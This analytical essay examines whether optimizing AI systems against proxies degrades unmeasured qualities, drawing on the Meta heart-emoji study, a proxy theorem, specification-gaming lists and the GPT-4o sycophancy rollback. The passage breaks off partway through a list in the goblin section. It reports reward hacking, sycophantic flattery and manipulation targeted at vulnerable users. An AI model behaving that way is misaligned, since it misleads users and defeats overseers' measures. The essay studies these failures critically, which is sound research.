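# Late detection and selective reporting in the evidence that optimization degrades unmeasured qualities

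## The claim about unmeasured qualities and the evidence it needs

Developers improve an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want from the system but never covers all of it. Many people in AI safety claim that as developers push harder on a proxy, the qualities nobody is tracking get worse. This claim is related to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most of the evidence for the claim comes from cases that somebody noticed afterwards, often because users complained, and it is unclear how much such cases can establish.

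### An assistant tuned on thumbs-up

Suppose a company wants its chat assistant to be useful. Usefulness is hard to measure, but thumbs-up ratings from users are plentiful and free, so the company uses the thumbs-up rate as a proxy. It then trains the assistant with reinforcement learning from feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This process repeats many times. Users don't rate each of these replies themselves; usually a second model, trained on past ratings, predicts whether they would have given a thumbs-up.

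Before launch the company runs an offline evaluation, which puts the new version through fixed sets of test questions (maths, coding, safety) away from any user. It also runs an A/B test: some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares the thumbs-up rates. Suppose both checks come out well. Nobody has written a test for candour, meaning the readiness to tell a user that there is a hole in his business plan. People like praise, so the assistant may have become less candid while every number on the dashboard went up. Candour is then an unmeasured quality, a property people care about that is neither in the proxy nor tracked during the optimization. (OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, when a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users.)

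Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a real version of the example at Meta, with a heart emoji in place of the thumb. They trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight the training put on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3), on top of the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher. When the team read the replies, they found that the assistant also said goodbye more often. Replies containing "bye" went from 0.72% at zero weight to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and both heart-tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The goodbyes increased because users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice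 as likely as the average message to have one. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose.

### How common, how severe, and whether it only gets worse

The Meta experiment shows that tuning on user feedback can change a system in ways that no reward was designed to produce, and comparison with the untuned version makes the change hard to dispute. Three further questions remain open, and discussions of the subject tend to conflate them.

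The prevalence of degradation is the fraction of cases in which it occurs, but the total number of cases is usually unknown. To calculate prevalence, someone has to list every system, training run or reply in which a loss could have appeared and check them all, counting the ones where none did. Public collections of AI failures can't supply this. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a raw incident count depends on the true rate of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and the chance that anyone reports the harm, so a rising count may only mean more users or more press attention. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat reports of leading models gaming their tests with the same caution, as examples under particular conditions and "not prevalence estimates".

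The failure rate can differ greatly depending on whether the denominator is systems or conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on thumbs-up feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with the others. That model counts as a failed system, but it failed in at most about 2% of conversations.

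Judging severity requires different data. It requires the size of the loss, in units that matter to people, for mild cases as well as memorable ones. Relative changes can exaggerate the loss. The Meta assistant's goodbyes nearly quadrupled but still appeared in fewer than three replies per hundred. Averages can understate it, since an assistant that encourages a few vulnerable users in their drug habits and treats everyone else well will still have a good average. Williams and colleagues found that, on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, their manipulative models often scored about the same as they had before training.

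Another question is whether degradation is monotone, meaning that the quality only falls as optimization gets stronger (through more training steps, for example, or more distance from the starting model). Checking this requires measuring the same quality at several strengths; one reading before and one after aren't enough. Meta's measurements at three strengths show different patterns for different qualities. Goodbyes kept rising with the weight on hearts, whereas follow-up questions fell by about half at the lower weight and stayed at about that level at the higher one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports "mixed effects on sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear) from optimizing replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, with some forms rising and others falling.

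### Degradation against a control

"Worse" needs a comparison, and the one that matters is with the same system, at the same time, without the optimization. Write Q for the quality on some scale. Then

degradation = Q(control) − Q(optimized),

and a positive number is a loss. Meta's zero-weight version is a control in this sense. The tempting alternative is to compare the optimized system with its own past, which goes wrong whenever the quality was already on the move. Say that candour is the percentage of flawed plans in which the assistant points out the flaw. The numbers here are invented:

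| Candour without the tuning | Before | After, control | After, tuned | Before-and-after change | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already rising | 60 | 70 | 64 | +4 | 6 |
| Already falling | 60 | 50 | 50 | −10 | 0 |

In the top row, a team looking only at its own history would report a four-point gain even though the tuning had caused a six-point loss. In the bottom row, it would blame the tuning for a ten-point loss that would have happened without it, maybe because users had started to bring plans with subtler flaws.

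Health researchers have long dealt with this problem, which they call secular trends. *How to study improvement interventions* names these trends as the main drawback of before-and-after studies without controls. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, describe an example from HIV clinics. In clinics that joined a quality programme, the share of patients with the virus under control rose from 41% to 52%. In comparison clinics it rose from 44% to 50%. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all eleven points to the programme, but the other clinics gained six without it. The remaining difference of five points was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The calculation has to compare changes rather than final levels because the two groups started at different levels. Random assignment, as at Meta, mostly removes such starting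 differences.

Regression to the mean is a separate problem. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* gives the example of patients who may enter a care programme just after a health crisis and would have used the hospital less afterwards anyway. An AI team would face the same problem if it took its first measurement in the week when complaints peaked.

Studies often have no control group, so researchers extend the old trend and compare against that. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial, calls the trend expected without the intervention the counterfactual. In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a scheme that began paying British family doctors for meeting quality targets in 2004. For 19 indicators of care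 that the scheme never paid for, the median change against trend was 0.0 percentage points after one year and −1.9 after three, with the middle half of the indicators between −5.5 and +0.1. A one-year study would have missed this modest loss. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is doubtful for an indicator near its ceiling. Ho and colleagues made no three-year estimate where the projected line passed 100%, but a trend can flatten well before that.

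### Four dates

Any case of degradation has four dates, and it helps to keep them apart:

- onset, when the quality first drops below what it would have been;
- notice, when somebody sees that something is off;
- cause found, when somebody traces the loss to a particular change;
- public disclosure.

The time from onset to notice is the detection lag. Diagnosis and publication add their own delays.

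OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear and harmless example. ChatGPT had started using goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when complaints about an overfamiliar tone led it to check for verbal tics. It found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. OpenAI found the cause only after the launch of GPT-5.4 (it gives no exact date). A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had been favouring replies that mentioned creatures. OpenAI disclosed the problem on April 29, 2026, about five months or more after noticing it. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the goblins came back in that model.

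The gaps can be much shorter. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep replies brief. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company then ran a broader set of evaluations with and without individual lines of the prompt, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20 and published its account on April 23. This was a product change rather than training, but the comparison works the same way. Anthropic probably caught the problem quickly partly because it was already investigating complaints about other changes. Those complaints had begun in early March and had at first been hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

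The date a researcher assigns to an incident can change the findings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed in their filings. Dating every incident by its entry in a database, instead of by the start of the harm, added 106 incidents to those counted as "previously disclosed", because filings made after the harm began could then count as earlier disclosures. Reporting delays can be long even for events as conspicuous as self-driving-car incidents, for which Abraham and colleagues put the mean delay at 170 days.

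### Why the evidence comes late, and what it cannot reach

A loss of candour is much harder to notice than a car crash, and somebody has to think of a quality before anybody logs it. OpenAI counted uses of the word "goblin" because a safety researcher who had run into a few asked to have it added to the check. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, states formally that if no metric in a fixed set responds to a failure, that set will never detect it. The failure is found when someone adds a monitor, when harm becomes visible in another way, or when a person reads the outputs. The Meta team found the goodbyes largely by reading, a method that Han and colleagues concede doesn't scale. AI also has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes, so a failure that almost hurt someone may go publicly unrecorded.

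Researchers who think of a quality late can sometimes go back and measure it. OpenAI, for example, could compare how often the word "goblin" appeared before and after a launch. Candour is harder to measure, because scoring it requires the user's question, the full reply and some judgement of what an honest reply would have been. If the company has deleted the old conversations, perhaps for privacy, and can no longer run the old model, nobody can recover the baseline, and researchers can only guess the size of the loss.

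There is also a logical difficulty that better record-keeping would not remove. The claim is about qualities that nobody measures, but every test of it uses qualities that somebody eventually measured, and these may not resemble the rest. Braganza (2019), writing about science, medicine and markets in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, expects the easily quantified aspects of a goal to go into the proxy, "biasing corruption toward whatever is difficult to quantify". If so, the measured qualities are the safer ones, and the real losses are larger than the measured ones. But selection bias can also run the other way, because people measure a quality when they already suspect that it has fallen, and the qualities that held steady go unmeasured.

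We can't tell which effect is stronger from a collection of known cases. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that no monitoring flagged them at the time. But all 36 eventually came to light, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many incidents never did.

Braganza offers a partial solution. Some aspects of a goal are hard to assess or show up only in the long run. As long as they play little part in the competition, competitors are not under pressure to game them, so these aspects can serve as a test. His examples include the reproducibility of scientific results. For an AI system, this would mean measuring a quality that the developers neither rewarded nor monitored, and comparing it with a control. Whether the result applies to qualities that nobody ever measures depends on how representative the measured ones are, which requires a separate argument.

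This allows three views of the existing record. One is that the documented cases, together with the theory of what happens when an objective leaves things out, are enough to establish the claim. Another is that losses are more common than the record suggests, because people find many of them late and some never. The sceptical view is that losses are less common than the record suggests, because people report the striking cases and seldom supply a baseline or a denominator.

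## The view that documented cases and theory are enough

On the first view, theory and documented cases are enough to take the problem seriously without a survey of AI systems. Theory gives reason to expect that a system under pressure to raise its score will give up whatever the score ignores, if doing so helps. Documented cases show that this happens in practice, in systems that competent people built and were watching. Similarly, an engineer who understands why a certain part cracks, and has found several cracked ones, would start inspecting the others without waiting for a failure rate.

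### A model of an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the theoretical half of this argument into mathematics. A human cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot (their word for any AI agent) works from a description of only some of them. The model has these parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the human cares about. Attribute i can't fall below a floor, bᵢ.
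- The human's utility U(s) goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also goes up with every attribute, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.
- The robot's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L.
- The robot moves through possible states and, given unlimited time, pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

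Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model limits the sum of the squares of the four values to 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

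To see what happens, take some invented starting values, let no attribute go below zero, and let the robot trade diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement in equal steps:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The trade is good at first, because revenue was scarce and diversity plentiful, but it becomes bad after the second row. Gaining the final 1% of the proxy lowers utility by nearly 12%. A designer who compared only the first and third rows would think nothing had changed.

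Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. Theorem 1 is that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is that if an omitted attribute such as diversity were above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have settled. They remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". The human may not care much about the omitted attribute, or its floor may be acceptable.

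Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the human must end up worse off overall. For any level of utility u, however low, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or below if two conditions hold. First, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set (closed and bounded), which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. The reasoning extends the earlier swap. Because the set is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state the robot can still give up more of the omitted attribute for a slightly higher score, provided the floor leaves room. The state with the best attainable score therefore lies outside the set, so a robot that keeps raising its score until it reaches the best one must leave the set.

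Compactness sounds technical, but a familiar property is enough to produce it: diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The set is compact if sensitivity never rises, and shrinks towards zero, as the attribute grows. (The proof also needs U and C to be sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and the marginal cost of each attribute to stay above some positive number.) In other words, the thousandth unit of revenue is worth next to nothing to the human but still uses up resources that diversity could have had.

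This is a strong result for the first view. It holds for every optimization algorithm and every choice of proxy attributes, as long as at least one attribute is missing. It doesn't require a software bug or an error in measuring the attributes the proxy includes.

### The assumptions that do the work

NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) and published its peer reviews, which help show how much the result depends on its set-up. One reviewer complained that the assumptions of strict increase in every attribute were "doing a lot of work", and that a hasty reader could think more was happening than was. In the reviewer's paraphrase, Theorem 2 is close to a tautology: going arbitrarily far must do arbitrary harm unless there is some way to go arbitrarily far without such harm. The same reviewer called the assumption of separate terms "incredibly strong", but raised the paper's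 score after the authors promised a simpler presentation.

For the chat assistant, a strict increase in cost means that candour always competes with the thumbs-up rate for something scarce. That is plausible for candour about a bad business plan, since the same sentence can't both praise the plan and point out its flaw. It is much less plausible for accuracy, because users may well prefer the correct answer. Even when two qualities eventually compete, an assistant that starts out mediocre at both can improve at both before they conflict.

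The theorem also assumes unlimited time, but real training stops. In the table, a team that stopped at the second row would get the best outcome available. The theorem guarantees that a turning point exists, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular training run ends before or after that point.

The size of the harm depends on how low an omitted attribute can fall. With a floor of zero, utility in the table fell from 16 to 14.14, which is a loss but not a disastrous one. The outcome can be arbitrarily bad only if an omitted attribute can fall arbitrarily low. Candour is at its lowest when an assistant never points out a flaw. How bad that would be depends on users and their business plans, which the mathematics doesn't cover.

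The last assumption is that nobody ever changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves relax it by letting the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. If the robot also moves slowly and doesn't waste resources, every step can be an improvement until the most sensitive attributes are level with one another. They also consider a robot that must hold every omitted attribute constant, which removes the problem by construction. A reviewer objected that this could be undesirable in a changing world, because if a tree's height were an omitted attribute, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back.

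Developers do revise their rewards, which seems to weaken the argument seriously, but a defender of the first view can reasonably reply that this remedy is weakest for the unmeasured qualities in dispute. In the revised model, the human sees the whole state of the world before each update and knows how sensitive each attribute is. As the NeurIPS reviewer who raised the tree pointed out, anyone with the true utility function could make it the proxy. When a quality is unmeasured, the human doesn't see it fall and has no reason to revise the reward.

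Another reviewer rejected the set-up, arguing that AI systems do specific tasks and that engineers test each objective until the system performs acceptably. The claim about specific tasks is outdated, now that a single assistant writes code, drafts letters and comments on business plans. The point about testing still partly holds, but only for the qualities that engineers test.

### Three collections of cases

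The other half of the argument is the record of documented cases. Three collections from 2018 to 2020 did much to establish that record and are now historical documents.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures by selecting the highest scorers in each generation. The organizers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90, and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. In one, a researcher wanted creatures to evolve a way of walking, but because they were scored on average speed, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. Only one of the collection's four categories is about scores that failed to capture what the researcher wanted. Another covers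 bugs that evolution exploited, and the other two cover solutions that were better than expected or that resembled those of living things.

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list that merged several earlier ones. (Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking.) She invited readers to send in missing "interesting examples". She wanted behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". This rule is sensible for a list meant to illustrate a phenomenon, but it excludes the mild and ambiguous losses that would matter for judging how severe degradation usually is.

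Two years later, in *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's website, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wrote that "these behaviours are common" and that they had collected around 60 examples. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. The post doesn't count the systems in which someone could have found such behaviour, so "common" is an expert impression. Lehman and colleagues, also without a count, write that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises people.

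Krakovna's list started with 30 examples and had doubled by the time of DeepMind's post. After that it almost stopped growing. A copy stored in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest describing work from 2021. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) points to many publicized examples since late 2024, so the behaviour didn't stop. The length of such a list depends on how much effort people put into maintaining it, which is one reason not to infer a trend from it.

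The 62 entries also represent fewer than 62 independent observations. Fourteen cite Lehman and colleagues' collection, so the two sources largely can't corroborate each other on those cases. Three entries come from one 2018 paper on learning Atari games from human preferences, and three more are exploits by one game-playing program, PlayFun.

The list omits some information about frequency that its sources include. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that scored creatures on how far their lowest block rose from the ground. They write that "some evolved individuals" cheated by growing into a long pole with a heavy head and toppling over. The list's entry reads as though the creatures in general did this. Lehman and colleagues also mention that GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, is "often successful". The list includes two of its failures and, as one would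 expect, none of its successes.

A more basic problem is that many entries don't show degradation. The arm that flipped the Lego block failed to learn stacking, but it presumably couldn't stack before training either, so its score rose while its usefulness stayed the same. Such cases show that a proxy and a goal can diverge, which is necessary for the first view but doesn't establish that a quality got worse.

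One of the GenProg cases does show a loss. Researchers gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which counted as being in order. The original program is a natural control, and compared with it, the "repaired" version had lost all ability to sort.

The collections are useful more for the variety of their cases than for the number. Krakovna has found that people who hear of one case tend to reply that the designer should have closed the loophole. After hearing fifty, they find it harder to say this, because the loopholes have so little in common that nobody could have listed them beforehand. This is a fair argument against relying on foresight, and it holds even if gaming is rare, provided that the rare cases are hard to predict.

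### What an existence proof can establish

In 2025 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to Summerfield and colleagues, who had criticized the neighbouring field of AI scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers didn't intend. Hubinger, who had worked on several of the criticized studies, discussed how much anecdotes can show in that field.

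Hubinger largely agrees with them about anecdotes. He accepts an anecdote as an existence proof, a case showing that something can happen, as long as nobody reads more into it. He thinks the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. If researchers claim that a model has a propensity, a tendency to behave in some way in practice, controls are critical, because it is trivially easy to get almost any behaviour from a model by instructing it. If they claim only that a model is capable of something, one demonstration may be enough, as long as the behaviour is too sophisticated to be a fluke. He thinks controls matter less in red-teaming, where researchers search for any failure they can find, because they are trying to refute a claim such as "the model always follows its specification" and a single violation is enough to do so.

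These distinctions apply well to unmeasured qualities. If a developer says that optimizing its proxy never harms anything the proxy leaves out, the sorting program is enough to refute that as a general rule. But the claim at issue is about a tendency, so by Hubinger's own standard the evidence for it needs controls.

In one respect, degradation is harder to prove than the behavior in Hubinger's red-teaming case. A red-teamer who catches an assistant flattering a user has shown that the assistant flatters, but not that tuning on thumbs-up caused it, since the untuned version might flatter just as much. Proving even one case of degradation therefore requires a second version for comparison, or a baseline as obvious as the original sorting program. Most of the collected anecdotes lack the kind of comparison that the Meta experiment had.

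### From whether it happens to how often

Even if all of the roughly 60 cases in DeepMind's post are real losses, we cannot calculate the prevalence of such losses without knowing how many systems the cases came from. It would be 60% if they came from 100 systems and 0.1% if they came from 60,000.

The possibility of harm is sometimes enough reason to act without knowing how common unmeasured losses are, as a defender of this view may argue. Suppose that a thorough check for such losses costs $10,000 per system and always works, and that catching one saves $1 million (the figures are invented). The check pays for itself if more than 1% of systems have such a loss. If 60% do, the expected saving is $600,000 per system. If 0.1% do, it is only $1,000, less than the check costs. But if catching a loss saves $100 million, the expected saving at 0.1% is $100,000, and the developer should check.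 The view is therefore strongest when a loss would be enormous or irreversible, or when checking is cheap. For ordinary losses, a developer needs at least a rough idea of how common they are to decide whether to check.

Theory could supply that idea if its assumptions held everywhere. Every system with an incomplete proxy would then degrade eventually, and nobody would need to count how many do. The assumption that the proxy leaves out something people care about probably does hold nearly everywhere, but the others vary from system to system. The omitted quality must compete with the proxy for something scarce, the developer must keep optimizing past the turning point without revising the proxy, and the quality must be able to fall far. Someone would have to examine a representative set of systems to learn how often these conditions occur together.

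Doctors' time is scarce, so the model's logic seems to apply to the British payment scheme for family doctors. Yet the indicators of care that the scheme didn't pay for typically declined only a little, and only after the first year. The theorem is compatible with that result, but also with a collapse in the first month, because it doesn't specify how fast omitted attributes fall.

More recent theory raises the same question about frequency. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which an agent can reach a valuable final goal or remain at a stepping stone on the way to it. The proxy is correct except that it also rewards being at the stepping stone, at a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Once the agent goes for the goal, it has to spend a very long time elsewhere before it can earn any more reward, so its average reward is higher if it stays at the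 stepping stone forever. This small error in the proxy causes an almost complete failure. The paper then has to address whether real proxies typically contain this kind of error.

The documented cases and the theory also support each other less than they appear to. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mechanism, the robot takes resources from an omitted attribute and uses them to increase the proxy. Many of the collected cases work differently. GenProg returned an empty list because it found a gap in the test, not because sorting used up something that the test score needed. Creatures that gained speed from an error in simulated physics didn't trade anything away either. Such cases are good evidence that optimizers find errors in proxies, but they don't show how often shared resources force a loss in the way the theorem describes. To measure that, researchers would need cases where the omitted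 quality and the proxy demonstrably competed, including those where the quality held up.

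## The view that the record misses losses because they are found late or never

A quality may appear to have held up only because nobody has checked it yet. People who think the record undercounts losses believe this happens often, and that companies also don't disclose some of the losses they find. If so, a short list of documented cases is poor evidence that losses are rare.

### Why evidence goes missing

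Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the published evidence on AI systematically leaves out certain risks. (Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the theorem about incomplete proxies.) Their argument concerns AI evidence in general, not optimization against a proxy, so applying it to unmeasured qualities takes some care.

One of their complaints is selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes became hostile and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and organizational choices behind it. Without that report, people outside Microsoft cannot use the case to test the claim about proxies, because they cannot tell whether training towards some proxy produced the hostility or whether the underlying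 model would have behaved that way anyway.

Companies may also avoid recording problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side in court. Where no rule requires documentation, they expect companies to produce less of it. A loss that nobody recorded can't come out later through a leak or a lawsuit. But the advice is for companies in general, so it establishes a motive without showing how often AI developers act on it.

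The other relevant complaint is that hard-to-measure qualities are neglected. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make harmful statements about a demographic group, and anyone can check the result, but researchers still find subtler biases in the words and concepts that such models associate with different people. This closely resembles the candour problem, though it doesn't yet show degradation, because the subtle bias could have grown during the training, stayed the same, or shrunk less than the obvious kind. Only a comparison with the model before that training would show which happened.

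Casper and colleagues cite a study in which many benchmarks meant to assess harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability. A developer who relied on one of these benchmarks would see "safety" scores rise as models became more capable, whether or not the models became less harmful.

They also warn against being reassured by a history without failures. Nine successful launches preceded the Challenger disaster of 1986, and engineers discounted safety warnings partly because of them. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because even if every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

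These are good reasons to expect that some losses are missing from the record. They don't establish whether the record as a whole understates losses, since people also gain attention by reporting striking failures.

### How much evidence to demand

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) appears to take the opposing position. Seventeen researchers wrote it after a dispute over SB-1047, a proposed Californian law on advanced AI models. They write that if policymakers want to make heavy commitments, the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because major laws passed without a clear understanding of those risks may do more harm than good. Their call for researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines, is close to the demand for a control.

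Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can perpetuate itself. A government that waits for evidence before requiring anyone to look for it may wait forever if companies withhold the evidence or it is hard to gather. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list fifteen goals that process rules could serve, including incident reporting and regular reports on how a system behaves after release. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union required those regular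 reports.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also ask for more transparency, laboratory testing, continuous monitoring after release and a system for reporting adverse events, and they think a registry of capable models might help. The main difference is that Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want governments to require these measures now. They object that Bommasani and colleagues don't say what regulators should do about them.

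Even if both groups' proposals were adopted, many unmeasured losses would go unrecorded. An adverse-event system works when somebody recognizes an event as adverse, and Bommasani's group is mainly concerned with misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks. A user whose assistant failed to mention a flaw in his business plan has nothing to report, because he doesn't know about the flaw. Mandatory reporting would do more to reveal losses that companies find and keep quiet than losses that nobody finds.

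### The GPT-4o update, day by day

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of an assistant that became too flattering. OpenAI published its own account, and the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a long report, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations of the combined model, including those of its behaviour, generally looked good, and the A/B tests were favourable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this candidate, which staff called HH, stood out among several because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

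Some of the experienced testers who talk to every new OpenAI model before launch felt that something was slightly off, but they had no number to set against the good results. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but none of the evaluations that informed a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B tests than to its testers and launched the model. Sycophancy was measurable, since a competitor, Anthropic, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

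Events then moved fast:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began the rollout, and completed it the next day.
- Sunday, April 27: after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to dampen the flattery.
- Monday, April 28: it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
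- Friday, May 2: it published its detailed account, having put out a shorter one earlier in the week.

The flattery was thus noticed about three days after the rollout began, and the size of ChatGPT's audience surely helped. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million users a week. The flattery was also easy to ridicule. For example, the chatbot told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business.

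The two accounts differ on when people at OpenAI first noticed the sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and the testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI knew about the problem before the launch, and the delay came from how the company weighed the evidence rather than from a failure to see it.

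The cause is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither of its two accounts includes a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. The explanation is plausible and comes from the people with the best access, but the evidence for it is weaker than what Meta's randomized experiment provides for the goodbyes.

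### The flattery that stayed

The version OpenAI restored also had the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was an update from late March, known to staff as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing its gains in maths, science and coding. GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI didn't release its less validating successor, GPT-5, until August.

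Signs of trouble appeared before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked some of his staff to look into it. Neither the reporters nor OpenAI gives a figure for how much more flattering GG was than the previous version. The three-day lag therefore covers only the last and largest step of a longer change, and nobody has established when that change began.

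At that time, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but didn't yet check conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people.

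Dividing 560,000 by 50 would not measure the undercount, because the reporters' cases involved crises during conversations with the chatbot, while the sample includes people who would have been ill even if they had never used one. The comparison does show that a count of known cases is a poor guide to scale until somebody draws a sample.

Testing many models instead of waiting for complaints reveals a similar gap in the record. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested gave users more considerations in favour of their position than against it, and on average every model flattered them. This habit is common to the whole industry, yet it mostly did not become a public incident as OpenAI's rollback did. The finding gives the undercounting view only limited support, because it concerns how sycophantic the models are, not whether optimization made them so. The same measurements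 also show only a small, statistically insignificant rise in sycophancy since 2024, which doesn't fit the idea of a steady, unnoticed decline.

### How the goblins spread

It took months to explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. In November 2025, at a safety researcher's request, OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT used certain words and found that "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the earlier rates, so both words could still have been very rare after the increase. The company didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

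With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger rise. OpenAI looked again and found that the word was concentrated in replies written under "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Three of its figures are easy to confuse:

- 2.5% is the share of all ChatGPT replies that used the Nerdy personality.
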